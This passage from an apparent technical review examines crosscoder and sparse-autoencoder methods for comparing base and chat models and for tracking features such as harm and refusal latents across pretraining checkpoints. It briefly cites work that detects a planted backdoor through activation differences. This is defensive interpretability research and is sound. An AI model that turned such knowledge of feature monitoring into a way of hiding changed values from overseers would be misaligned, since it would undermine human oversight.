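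In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic returned to these latents in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They compared a base model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, both smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet. The cosine similarities between each latent's two decoder vectors again peaked near 1, with a broad tail that reached negative values. Latents in this tail often fired on a single token and in specific contexts, so many may represent particular words rather than broad concepts such as harm.

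Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also generated artificial activations for two imaginary models that shared most of their features. Rotating the shared features by larger angles produced lower cosines, which they took as support for reading such latents as "same features, used differently". The simulation supports only the "same features" part, because it contains no later layers that could use the features.

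### How a shared concept can look exclusive

Exclusive latents have received more attention. Minder and colleagues repeated Anthropic's comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. They used layer 13 activations on a mixture of web text and conversations. They first trained a crosscoder with the original loss, which they call an L1 crosscoder after its penalty. By the relative norm difference, 3,176 of its latents were exclusive to the chat model, or "chat-only". Many were hard to interpret, and Minder and colleagues identified two ways the loss could make latents falsely appear chat-only.

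In *Complete Shrinkage*, the penalty pushes the base model's decoder vector all the way to zero even though the concept is present in the base model. Suppose a harm latent fires at strength 1 on some inputs. The chat model represents harm there with a vector of length 1, and the base model does so with a vector of length 0.4. If u is the length of the base decoder vector, the base model's part of the loss on each of these inputs is

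(0.4 − u)² + λu

which is smallest at u = 0.4 − λ/2. With λ = 0.8, the best length is zero. The chat decoder vector also shrinks, but only from 1 to 0.6. The relative norm difference should be 0.8, which is outside the range for exclusive latents, but the crosscoder gives a value of 1. A researcher would conclude that the base model had no concept of harm, when it had a weaker one.

In *Latent Decoupling*, the concept is present in the base model, but other latents reconstruct it there. One instance is the ten-input example, where two exclusive latents had the same loss as a shared latent with a smaller exclusive one.

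To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a check called Latent Scaling. It takes a chat-only latent and asks how much of its chat decoder vector would best help to explain the base model's activations. If A is the base model and B the chat model, the best multiple is

βᵢᴬ = argmin_β Σₓ ‖β fᵢ(x) dᵢᴮ − aᴬ(x)‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

βᵢᴬ = Σₓ fᵢ(x) (dᵢᴮ · aᴬ(x)) / (‖dᵢᴮ‖² Σₓ fᵢ(x)²)

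They compute βᵢᴮ the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio νᵢ = βᵢᴬ/βᵢᴮ. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

The ratio ν is easiest to understand when features are either on or off. A model's β is then the strength of the concept in that model times the fraction of the latent's firing inputs on which the model represents the concept. For example, an L1 crosscoder might describe the widened harm concept with a base-only latent that fires on the four injuries and a chat-only latent that fires on all six inputs, the four injuries and two insults. The base model represents harm on four of the six inputs where the chat-only latent fires, so ν = 4/6 ≈ 0.67. Most of what this latent represents was therefore already in the base model, even though the latent appeared exclusive to the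 chat model.

The same calculation can show which artefact is responsible. The cause is Complete Shrinkage if the latent helps to explain the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and Latent Decoupling if it helps to explain the part that the crosscoder did reconstruct. Minder and colleagues found both in Gemma. Of the 3,176 latents identified as chat-only, 2,132 had ν above 0.6, so about two-thirds were falsely identified.

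### Limiting the number of active latents

To fix these problems, Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. A BatchTopK crosscoder processes a batch of n inputs, keeps only the nk largest activities, again weighted by decoder norms, and sets the rest to zero. They used k = 100, so an average of 100 latents were active per input. Because the loss no longer penalizes decoder norms, shrinking a useful vector to zero no longer lowers it. The limit also breaks the tie behind Latent Decoupling in favor of sharing, as in the ten-input example.

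The results changed a lot. In the table, a latent is exclusive if only the later model in each pair uses it, and an exclusive latent is false if its ν is above 0.6. All the numbers come from Minder and colleagues.

| Models compared | Exclusive latents, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
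| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical fine-tuning | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

The zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence that specialized training and reinforcement learning create no new concepts, because BatchTopK favors shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, BatchTopK selects a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When they chose the active latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling. Even if training created no new concepts, it could have changed old ones. Such changes might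 appear in the shared latents, which Minder and colleagues left largely unexplored.

### How much of the chat model's behavior the latents explain

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting that model's behavior. To test for effects, Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between this hybrid's next-token predictions and the chat model's. If the latents capture what fine-tuning changed, adding them should reduce the divergence.

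On 512 conversations, replacing the base side of every latent with the chat side removed 59% of the divergence over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The two crosscoders did almost equally well. The first few tokens matter especially for refusals, because a model usually shows within a few words whether it will help. Over whole responses, however, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than the part it could. The dictionary therefore misses much of the difference in behavior, and it may also miss some value-relevant features.

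Minder and colleagues then took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference and split them in half. The half most specific to the chat model removed 50% of the divergence over the early tokens, and the other half removed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about the same as, or worse than, the bottom half. But when they ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling, the best half almost matched BatchTopK. Both dictionaries had captured much the same differences, but in the L1 crosscoder the decoder norms were a poor way to identify the latents that contained them.

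### Refusals, false information and personal questions

The chat-only latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder were also much easier to interpret. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, and another on unethical content based on stereotypes. The stereotype latent reached an activation of 48 when a user said they really disliked French people, but stayed at zero when a user asked how to build a bomb. A third latent fires when the user states something false. A fourth responds to personal questions, especially about the model itself. "When were you scared?" produced an activation of 57, while "When are people scared?" produced only 16.

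The chat model thus has separate latents for at least two kinds of request that it might refuse. In terms of the running example, fine-tuning may have split a broad concept of harm in two, or the base model may have already distinguished dangerous instructions from prejudice. The divergence test adds latents hundreds at a time, so it cannot show that any one of them is value-relevant. Showing that would require steering or ablating each latent individually.

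About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that show where each turn in a conversation begins and ends. When Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's activations on template tokens alone, it performed as well as or slightly better than it did with the half of the latents most specific to the chat model. By the end of the user's turn, the chat model has processed the whole request, and it seems to store some of the results at the template tokens there.

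If a harm latent fires on the template marker at the end of a request, a list of its strongest tokens will show the same marker again and again, so researchers need to vary the request before it to find out what the concept covers. A latent could also look new simply because the chat model stores an old concept in a new place. The base model has had little reason to use these markers, so even a familiar concept of harm might be absent from its activations there. Results from an independently trained crosscoder that had not seen Gemma's template are consistent with this. Only 1.6% of its latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3% for the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues, though the independent crosscoder also had a much smaller dictionary.

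Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a truly new latent from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted. Latent Scaling does not help, because it only checks whether a concept was already active on the same inputs, not whether it was active on different ones. In the ten-input example, if the crosscoder finds the preferable solution, it has a shared latent for injuries and a chat-only latent for insults. The base model does not represent harm on either insult, so the chat-only latent has a ratio of exactly 0 and passes as perfectly specific to the chat model. Yet it has the same direction as the old harm concept and differs only in covering new cases.

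### Mirrored latents

In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only latent and a base-only latent whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. If both latents in a pair described the same unchanged concept, they should fire together, so the researchers measured how often one was highly active while the other was not. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together. The researchers concluded that the two models may represent some concepts in the same way but use them differently.

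This is the closest these comparisons come to observing migration directly. But the 109 pairs include only about 3% of the chat-only latents, and nobody has shown that any of them affects a choice about harm or honesty. Requiring a high cosine similarity also excludes any concept whose direction rotated while its activation pattern changed.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed something similar in Anthropic's models. They consistently found almost as many latents exclusive to the base model as to the fine-tuned model, and those they could interpret fired in similar contexts. One suggestion was that fine-tuning had adjusted existing features. For instance, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model's version also responds to whatever in the request calls for a refusal.

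They tested this idea in a simulation. The two models drew on the same pool of features, but some features tended to be active at different times in each model. The crosscoder represented these features as exclusive latents, with equal numbers for each model. Counting exclusive latents would wrongly suggest that one model had lost a set of concepts and the other had gained a new set, when both models had every concept. The simulation shows that migration can produce mirrored latents, but it doesn't show that migration produced the ones in Claude. An open replication on Gemma did not find the same symmetry, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues thought the details of their models or training data might explain the difference.

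The BatchTopK crosscoder seems to remove these pairs. Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent in it whose direction had a cosine above 0.9 with any latent that was shared or leaned towards the base model. They reasonably took this as evidence that decoupling was less of a problem, but it is a difficulty for anyone looking for migration. If a concept gains new cases and keeps its direction, BatchTopK should ideally describe it with just such a pair, a shared latent and a chat-only latent that have the same vector.

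Both crosscoders describe the same two models, so if the 60% of pairs that fired in different contexts reflected a real difference, that difference must still exist in the models. BatchTopK favors shared latents, so it may have combined the old and new cases into one, with some error. If so, BatchTopK, though more reliable for finding new concepts, is worse at showing when old ones have spread.

### Making room for differences

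Another problem is that exclusive latents often fire on seemingly unrelated things. In Anthropic's models, they were active about ten times as often as shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for both models, but it also reduces the error for both. When it is worth including at all, its net benefit is therefore double that of a comparable exclusive latent. An exclusive latent has to fire more often to be included, which it can do by covering several concepts.

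Their simulations support this. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often when the dictionary had far more latents than features, but exclusive latents fired more often when there were fewer latents relative to features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents, forced each to have the same decoder vector in both models, and reduced their penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual amount. These latents could represent much of what the models had in common. Most of the remaining exclusive latents then represented a single concept, often related to using tools or being a chatbot, although they were still mirrored.

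*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) introduced the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into latents exclusive to model A, latents exclusive to model B, and shared latents. It reconstructs each model's activations using only that model's exclusive latents and the shared ones. An exclusive latent therefore receives no training signal from the other model, so training does not push it to become shared.

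In a simulation with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too. Some of these false positives were shared concepts that the crosscoder had assigned to just one model. Results on real models also varied slightly between training runs. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, all three runs found a latent in Qwen that steers its answers towards Chinese Communist Party narratives, but only two found a latent in Llama for American exceptionalism. The study reports that most of the exclusive latents captured no meaningful difference in behavior, and Anthropic cautions that the method is "not a silver bullet".

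The method is less promising for successive checkpoints, because it again produced mirrored latents in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions. According to the study, "exclusive" also describes a representation, not a concept. Llama may be able to interpret Chinese political narratives well without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. By the same reasoning, an exclusive harm latent in a chat model would not show that the base model had no concept of harm.

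The study's test of exclusivity may be more useful here than its crosscoder. The test fits a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, uses it to translate a latent's vector, steers each model with its version of the vector, and has a third model rate how similar the resulting behavior is. Researchers could apply the same test to the few thousand shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet whose directions disagreed, which could show whether fine-tuning changed what those latents do.

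### Dictionaries of differences

A more radical approach is to describe only the differences between the models. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's on each input and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result. Anything identical in both models cancels out, so the whole dictionary is available to represent the changes.

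On Gemma 2 2B, this dictionary removed 88% of the divergence between the hybrid and the chat model, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. Its reconstruction error also contained much less of the relevant information. A version with only 2,304 latents still removed 82%, so the improvement does not depend on a larger dictionary. The comparison favors the new method, since the task is to reconstruct the difference and only this dictionary was trained on it. But a crosscoder used for model diffing is supposed to find the difference too. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports the same ranking in a small test with a planted change, and *Delta-Crosscoder* argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to the changes made by narrow fine-tuning.

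A dictionary of differences is less suited to tracking a concept's identity. The table below applies it to variations on the ten-input example, in which inputs 1 to 4 describe injuries and inputs 5 and 6 contain insults. The vector v is the original direction for harm, and u and w are other directions.

| Change from base to fine-tuned model | Difference in activations | What the dictionary would contain |
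|---|---|---|
| Harm spreads from injuries to insults | v on the insults | A latent for insults |
| A new concept of insult appears | u on the insults | A latent for insults |
| Harm fires 50% more strongly | 0.5v on the injuries | A latent for injuries |
| The direction for harm turns from v to w | w − v on the injuries | A latent for injuries |
| Harm drops inputs 3 and 4 and gains the insults | −v on inputs 3 and 4, v on the insults | Two latents with opposite directions |

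All five changes are visible, whereas a crosscoder's decoder norms would not show them all. But a researcher who looks only at where the latents fire could not distinguish the first row from the second. In one case, an existing concept has widened, and everything attached to it, including refusals, may now apply to insults. In the other, the model has learned something new that may not be attached to anything. The third and fourth rows are just as easy to confuse.

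A researcher who also has a dictionary for the base model can resolve this by checking whether the latent for insults points along v, the direction the base model already used for harm. This would partly overcome the limitation that Minder and colleagues describe, at least for concepts that have spread without turning. If a concept has done both, its new cases may still look like a new concept.

### Whether one checkpoint can control a shared latent

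None of these methods for finding exclusive latents guarantees that the two models contribute equally to a shared latent's activity.

Evidence for such an imbalance comes from crosscoders that span several layers of one model. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers of each of four small language models. They compared two measures of how widely a latent is spread across the layers. The first is the sum of the latent's decoder norms divided by the largest, which ranges from 1, if the latent writes to one layer, to 8, if it writes equally to all of them. The second, functional coherence, applies the same calculation to the average change in the latent's activity, relative to its original value, when each layer's activations are zeroed in turn at the crosscoder's input. It also ranges from 1 to 8.

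In Pythia-410M, the decoder norms gave an average above 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. The typical latent wrote to almost every layer, but one or two layers largely determined when it fired. Latents that depended on a single layer tended to represent superficial patterns, such as digits or closing brackets.

Demou and colleagues did not compare different models, and they distinguish this problem from the false exclusive latents that Minder and colleagues found. Any claim that the problem also affects comparisons of checkpoints is therefore an inference, but there is some reason to suspect that it does. Nearby layers of a model contain much of the same information, so reading just one of them is often enough for an encoder. The same layer in a base model and its fine-tuned version should share at least as much information.

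If it does happen, the crosscoder could hide a widened concept. Suppose a shared harm latent reads only the fine-tuned model and fires whenever that model represents harm. The base model represents harm in the same direction and at the same strength, but only on a fraction p of those inputs. If the penalty is ignored, the base decoder vector that minimizes the squared error is p times as long as the fine-tuned model's. The relative norm difference is then

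Δ = ½ (1 + (1 − p)) = 1 − p/2

This stays within the range for shared latents whenever p is at least 0.8. Up to a fifth of the cases that the fine-tuned model represents as harmful could therefore be new, and the latent would still count as shared, with perfectly aligned decoder vectors. If the fine-tuned model had instead stopped representing some cases as harmful, the latent would not fire on them, and they would appear only in the base model's error or in another latent.

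Researchers could adapt functional coherence to test for this without retraining the crosscoder. They would zero each checkpoint's activations in turn and measure how much each shared latent changed. With two checkpoints, a latent would score 2 if it depended on both equally and 1 if it depended on only one. For each low-scoring latent, they could then check directly whether the other checkpoint also represents the concept on the inputs where the latent fires.

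## Features followed through pretraining

A model already has most of its concepts when fine-tuning begins. To watch those concepts form, researchers need pretraining checkpoints, which the developers of leading models rarely publish. Most of this work therefore uses Pythia, a family of small open models with 154 public checkpoints from steps 0 to 143,000.

### When features form and how long they last

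For *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 of these checkpoints at once, using activations from a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. They took 20 of the 32 from before step 10,000, where they wanted the most detail.

In an ordinary crosscoder, a latent has the same activity at every checkpoint. Ge and colleagues relaxed this slightly. Their encoder computes one score zᵢ(x) for each input, but the latent fires at checkpoint t only if

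zᵢ(x) ‖dᵢᵗ‖ > θᵢ

where θᵢ is a learned threshold. A latent can therefore switch off at checkpoints where its decoder vector is short. As the vector grows, inputs with lower scores begin to pass the threshold, so the latent can gain cases. It can't swap some cases for others, because the scores themselves are the same at every checkpoint.

Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed from random initialization, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points. Before step 1,000, the model was mainly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. More complex features tended to arrive later. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the preceding token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while latents that recognize a repeated phrase mostly arose between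 steps 10,000 and 100,000. Across 100 random latents, however, peak time correlated only modestly (0.31) with complexity as rated by Claude Sonnet 4.

Most features lasted once they had formed. Ge and colleagues define a latent's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, and most of the latents that emerged during training exceeded that threshold at more than 60% of checkpoints. This result is stronger than it sounds, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 and never disappeared would score just 66%. The uneven spacing of the checkpoints also distorts comparisons between features. A feature that existed from step 1,000 to step 9,000 would have a lifetime of nine checkpoints, while one that existed from step 47,000 to the end would have a lifetime of eight, although it lasted twelve times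 as many steps.

The directions of these features changed drastically around step 1,000. A typical latent's decoder vectors before and after that point were nearly perpendicular. The vectors then rotated more slowly, and the final ones still had a notable cosine similarity with those from just after the turn. The sudden turn may be partly an artifact, because these latents had hardly formed before step 1,000. Their earlier decoder vectors were short and may have been mostly noise, rather than an earlier direction for the concept. The slower rotation is better evidence that the features changed direction, since by then the vectors were long enough for their directions to be meaningful.

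Ge and colleagues also checked whether decoder norms measure a feature's strength. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a latent fires. The classifier's error fell as the latent's decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. This makes the norm a reasonable guide to how clearly a checkpoint distinguishes the latent's inputs from others. But the classifiers at all 32 checkpoints predicted the firing of the same crosscoder latent, so the test might not reveal whether one checkpoint's own concept was wider or narrower.

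The overall pattern also appeared in two further training runs of Pythia-160M, in a GPT-2 model, with a different text corpus, and with half as many checkpoints.

### What an interpretable latent can hide

A crosscoder could in principle merge unrelated features from different checkpoints into one latent, but Ge and colleagues argue that theirs did not. A latent that merged an early feature for injuries with a late feature for French verbs, for example, would have to fire on both kinds of text at every checkpoint where it was active. This would add reconstruction errors, which the loss penalizes. If merging happened anyway, the latent would fire on an incoherent mixture of text, which Ge and colleagues say their interpretability evaluation rules out.

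The paper's evaluation is a complexity rating, for which Claude Sonnet 4 read the ten strongest examples for each of 100 latents, summarized them in a sentence and rated them from 1 to 5. The scale runs from a single word to diverse contexts with a unifying theme, and it has no score for examples with nothing in common. A model that must write a summary will usually find some common theme, so the ratings are weak evidence that merging does not occur, even between completely unrelated features.

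The argument is even weaker against migration, because a feature that migrates stays related to what it was before. If a harm feature covers injuries at first and later covers insults too, a latent that fires on both looks coherent, and people would label it "harm". The examples also come from a single list for all checkpoints, so the label can't differ between checkpoints.

A crosscoder trained on many checkpoints can easily miss a late change. In the ten-input example, suppose the harm feature forms at step 1,000 and covers the four injuries at 21 checkpoints, but covers the two insults only at the last five. If a single latent fires on the injuries alone, the crosscoder fails to reconstruct two insults at five checkpoints, for a total error of 10. If the latent fires on all six inputs with a decoder vector of length 1, it wrongly adds harm to two insults at 16 checkpoints, for an error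 of 32. The error is therefore much lower when the latent leaves out the insults and misses the change. The crosscoder could avoid both errors by using a second latent for the insults, if one is available, but to a researcher this would look like a new concept emerging late in training.

A more direct test would rank the inputs separately for each checkpoint, by the component of that checkpoint's activations along its own decoder vector. Researchers could then label the 32 lists independently and see whether the labels agree.

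### One concept spread over several latents

Ge and colleagues found the opposite error, in which the crosscoder splits a concept between latents. Three of their latents fired on long passages of repeated text. Each existed for one continuous stretch of training, and the stretches did not overlap. Someone who looked only at decoder norms would twice conclude that one concept had disappeared and another had formed.

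They searched dictionaries of different sizes for related latents, defined as those whose decoder vector at some checkpoint had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such latent was active at each checkpoint, but the total over all of training increased as the dictionary grew from 6,144 to 98,304 latents.

Ge and colleagues suggest that the model was refining when the feature fires, and that the successive latents recorded these refinements. If so, this is a case of migration. Rotation alone would not require a split, since a shared latent can have a different direction at every checkpoint. A less interesting possibility is that the crosscoder split a feature that fired on the same inputs throughout. Two latents that fire on the same inputs during separate periods incur the same penalty as one latent that fires throughout. Minder and colleagues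 found a similar tie in L1 crosscoders. Limited dictionary space discourages the split, but less so when the dictionary is large. Comparing the successive latents' scores on the same inputs would help to decide between the explanations.

The features responsible for a behavior can also change during training. To choose the right verb in "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match it to "teachers" rather than "desk". Ge and colleagues estimated how much each latent contributed to this choice at each checkpoint. Latents for plural nouns appeared first. Later, the largest contributor shifted among three latents that mark the intervening phrase or its end. If something similar happened with harmful requests, a model could keep refusing the same ones while the features responsible for its refusals changed.

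### Causal roles that change under one label

A decoder norm measures how much a latent helps rebuild a checkpoint's activations, which may differ from how much the model relies on it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured reliance more directly in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. They chose checkpoints near sharp changes in the model's grammar or activations.

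Their test was whether the verb agrees with the subject. After "The octopi", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". For a prompt x, let

m(x) = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

The indirect effect of latent i at checkpoint c is the amount by which m rises when they remove the latent:

IEᵢ(c) = m(x without latent i) − m(x)

A positive value means that the latent was supporting the correct answer. Removing thousands of latents one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects with integrated gradients. This method scales a latent's activity between zero and its actual value, averages the slope of m at ten points along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in activity. They then compared two checkpoints using the Relative Indirect Effect,

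RelIEᵢ = |IEᵢ(c₂)| / (|IEᵢ(c₁)| + |IEᵢ(c₂)|)

If removing a latent raises m by 0.6 at the first checkpoint and by 0.2 at the second, its RelIE is 0.25. With three checkpoints, RelIE gives each checkpoint's share of the total effect.

To validate RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important latents for each task, one by one, and compared the effects at two checkpoints. RelIE's rank correlation with the ratio of these effects averaged about 0.95 in both Pythia and OLMo, compared with 0.79 and 0.84 for relative decoder norms, the usual measure. In one comparison of early Pythia checkpoints, the correlation was 0.93 for RelIE and only 0.32 for decoder norms. The test favors RelIE somewhat because they had selected the latents by their indirect effects, but it shows that decoder norms can be a poor guide to when the model relies on a feature.

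The table gives some of their results for Pythia-1B, with checkpoints identified by the number of tokens the model had seen.

| What the latent detects | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
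| The noun "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The latent for "-ans" gradually lost importance, while the one for prepositions became important only late in training. Plural nouns for people mattered most at the middle checkpoint. "Man" and "woman" mattered early, contributed much less at 4 billion tokens, and then mattered again. Other latents may have filled their role in between, since at 4 billion tokens Pythia relied on several that had little or no effect at the other two checkpoints, including one for regular plural nouns. Bayazit and colleagues found that few latents lost importance and then regained it, and that those that did were generally less interpretable than others, often firing on punctuation or random tokens.

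Each latent in the table has one label for all three checkpoints because the crosscoder gives it one activation pattern, from which the annotators wrote one description. The shared label is therefore not evidence that the latent's meaning stayed the same. The table does show that a latent can have substantial effects at one checkpoint and almost none at another. A harm feature could likewise keep its label even if refusals stopped depending on it.

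RelIE uses absolute values, so it can miss a reversal in a latent's effect. A latent that supports the correct answer at one checkpoint and equally supports the wrong answer at the next would score 0.5, the same as a latent whose role never changed. For a value-relevant feature, such a reversal could mean switching from causing refusals to preventing them. Anyone who adapts RelIE to such features should also report the sign of the effect.

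The crosscoders also used the L1 loss, which can make one concept look like two. The latent for regular plural nouns mattered almost exclusively at the 4-billion-token checkpoint, and another, for plural nouns in technical writing, mattered only at the 286-billion-token checkpoint. The model may have replaced a general concept with a specialized one, or the crosscoder may have split one lasting concept between two latents.

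BLOOM is a more suggestive case. After 6 billion tokens of training, many of its important latents fired in only one language, such as a latent for the main verb in English sentences. Later in training, more of the important latents worked across languages, including one for relative pronouns such as "that" and "que". Bayazit and colleagues describe this as language-specific features merging into more universal ones. If so, the concepts extended to new cases, as an English concept of harm would if it came to cover descriptions of harm in French. But the language-specific features might instead have faded as separate multilingual ones formed. To tell which happened, researchers would need to check whether the later feature inherited the earlier one's direction or effects.

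### When outputs lag behind what the model represents

Indirect effects depend on the model's outputs, and early in training these can be a misleading guide to what the model represents. The last step in producing an output is to multiply the final hidden state, the activation after the last layer, by the unembedding matrix. This matrix, also called the readout, has one row for each token. If the hidden state is h and the row for token v is wᵥ, the token's score is h · wᵥ. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

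Δh · wᵥ + h · Δwᵥ + Δh · Δwᵥ

so it can rise because the hidden state changed, because the readout changed, or both.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Learning to Read Out*. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher probability than "are". When the researchers applied the final checkpoint's readout to the same hidden state, the correct "are" became the more likely verb. By step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a linear classifier could tell from the hidden state whether the subject was singular or plural with nearly perfect accuracy, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance.

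They then tracked the readout by training a crosscoder on its rows instead of on activations. In Pythia, the readout reorganized most between about steps 512 and 1,600. To test whether the readout's speed of learning matters, they trained small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. When the readout learned faster, the gap between what the hidden states contained and what the outputs showed closed sooner, although the models' final losses were within 0.06 nats of one another.

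This makes the earliest changes that Bayazit and colleagues report harder to interpret. Their last Pythia checkpoint, at 286 billion tokens, is step 143,000, so 1 billion tokens corresponds to about step 500 and 4 billion to step 2,000. Most of the readout's reorganization happened between those steps. A latent whose effect grew over that interval may have represented the same thing throughout but been unable to affect the choice of verb until the readout changed. This confound should matter much less later in training, when each hidden state works best with its own readout or one from a neighboring checkpoint.

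Ge and colleagues placed their turning point at step 1,000, midway through the same window. They measured it in a middle layer, so the readout can't have produced it directly, but several parts of the network may have been reorganizing together.

He and colleagues also found that the choice of checkpoints can determine how a feature appears to develop. In their main crosscoder for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the proportion fell to 0.02%. They took their crosscoder's main design from Ge and colleagues' study, so it would be worth checking whether the fading features in that study also depend on the earliest checkpoints.

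### Activation patterns that settle before directions

Stecher and colleagues trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints instead of a shared dictionary, on four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched latents across checkpoints by the correlation between their activation patterns, and counted a latent as long-lived if its chain of matches covered at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 long-lived latents in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. Most already existed at step 1,000, when the smaller model was still bad at predicting text.

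By then, the activation patterns of these latents were already close to their final form, but their decoder vectors were barely more similar to their final versions than random vectors would be. The vectors' directions kept changing for most of the remaining training.

In the transplant experiment described earlier, the decoder vectors from step 1,000 raised Pythia-160M's loss by 0.96 nats, and removing the latents raised it by 0.90. The confidence interval for removal runs from 0.51 to 1.26, so the old vectors were about as bad as having no latents. In Pythia-410M, the old vectors raised the loss by 0.61 nats and removal raised it by 0.52. The interval for removal was much narrower, from 0.48 to 0.56, so the old vectors seem to have been slightly worse than having no latents.

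Restoring only the old encoder rows, which determine when each latent fires, raised the loss by 0.58 nats in the smaller model and 0.44 in the larger. The encoders also had to change for the latents to keep firing on the same inputs.

Matching by direction would therefore fail to match most of these features between step 1,000 and the end of training, even though they fired on much the same text throughout. For the same reason, a detector or steering vector made at step 1,000 would probably be useless by the end. Matching by direction becomes safer later in training, as the features' directions rotate more slowly.

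Stecher and colleagues chose these latents because their activation patterns matched across checkpoints, so it is not surprising that the patterns were stable. Because they did not also select for stable directions, some of the contrast between patterns and directions comes from how they chose the latents.

The large effects on loss also came from latents that were hard to interpret. In Pythia-160M, 19 of the 51 latents were of this kind, firing mostly on fragments of characters, encoding errors and similar noise. Removing them raised the loss by 0.91 nats, though the interval was very wide, from 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which responded to recognizable features of grammar and discourse, raised it by 0.001. The transplant experiment may therefore be of little use for understanding the directions of meaningful concepts.

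An earlier study by Xu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion using inherited dictionaries, each of which started from the previous one. A latent's direction often kept drifting until late in training, even after its meaning had stabilized. The drift appeared even though inheritance should have made the directions look more stable than they were.

Xu and colleagues also documented one of the clearest apparent cases of a latent changing what it responds to. At step 0, one latent in Pythia-410M fired on the word "firm" in any sense, including "hold firm" and "oil firm". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, its strongest examples still included a firm mattress, but by the end they were all companies, mostly law firms. Labeling the latent "firm" at every checkpoint would have hidden this change. However, these are only a few of the latent's strongest examples, so it might still have responded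 weakly to mattresses. Another latent could also have taken over the non-company meaning when the dictionary was retrained.

Xu and colleagues warn that the details of histories like this one are unreliable, because retraining can change which features a dictionary selects. To check their results, they ran the procedure backward from the final checkpoint and saw the same general trends, but this does not confirm what happened to any particular latent.

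The conclusion that meaning settles before direction has a wider problem. All of these studies are well suited to finding a stable meaning with a changing direction, but badly suited to finding a stable direction whose concept comes to cover different cases, which is the more worrying possibility for a model's values. A crosscoder gives each latent almost the same activation pattern at every checkpoint and lets its direction vary. Stecher and colleagues selected latents with stable activation patterns, and Xu and colleagues measured drift in latents whose meaning they had already judged to be stable.

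Improving loss does not show that a model's features are stable. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active latents fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss continued to improve. Stecher and colleagues trained a dictionary on ten times as much data and recovered only one more latent, so too little dictionary training did not cause the drop. The activations had become concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and the dictionary could no longer describe them well.

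### How much two dictionaries of the same model disagree

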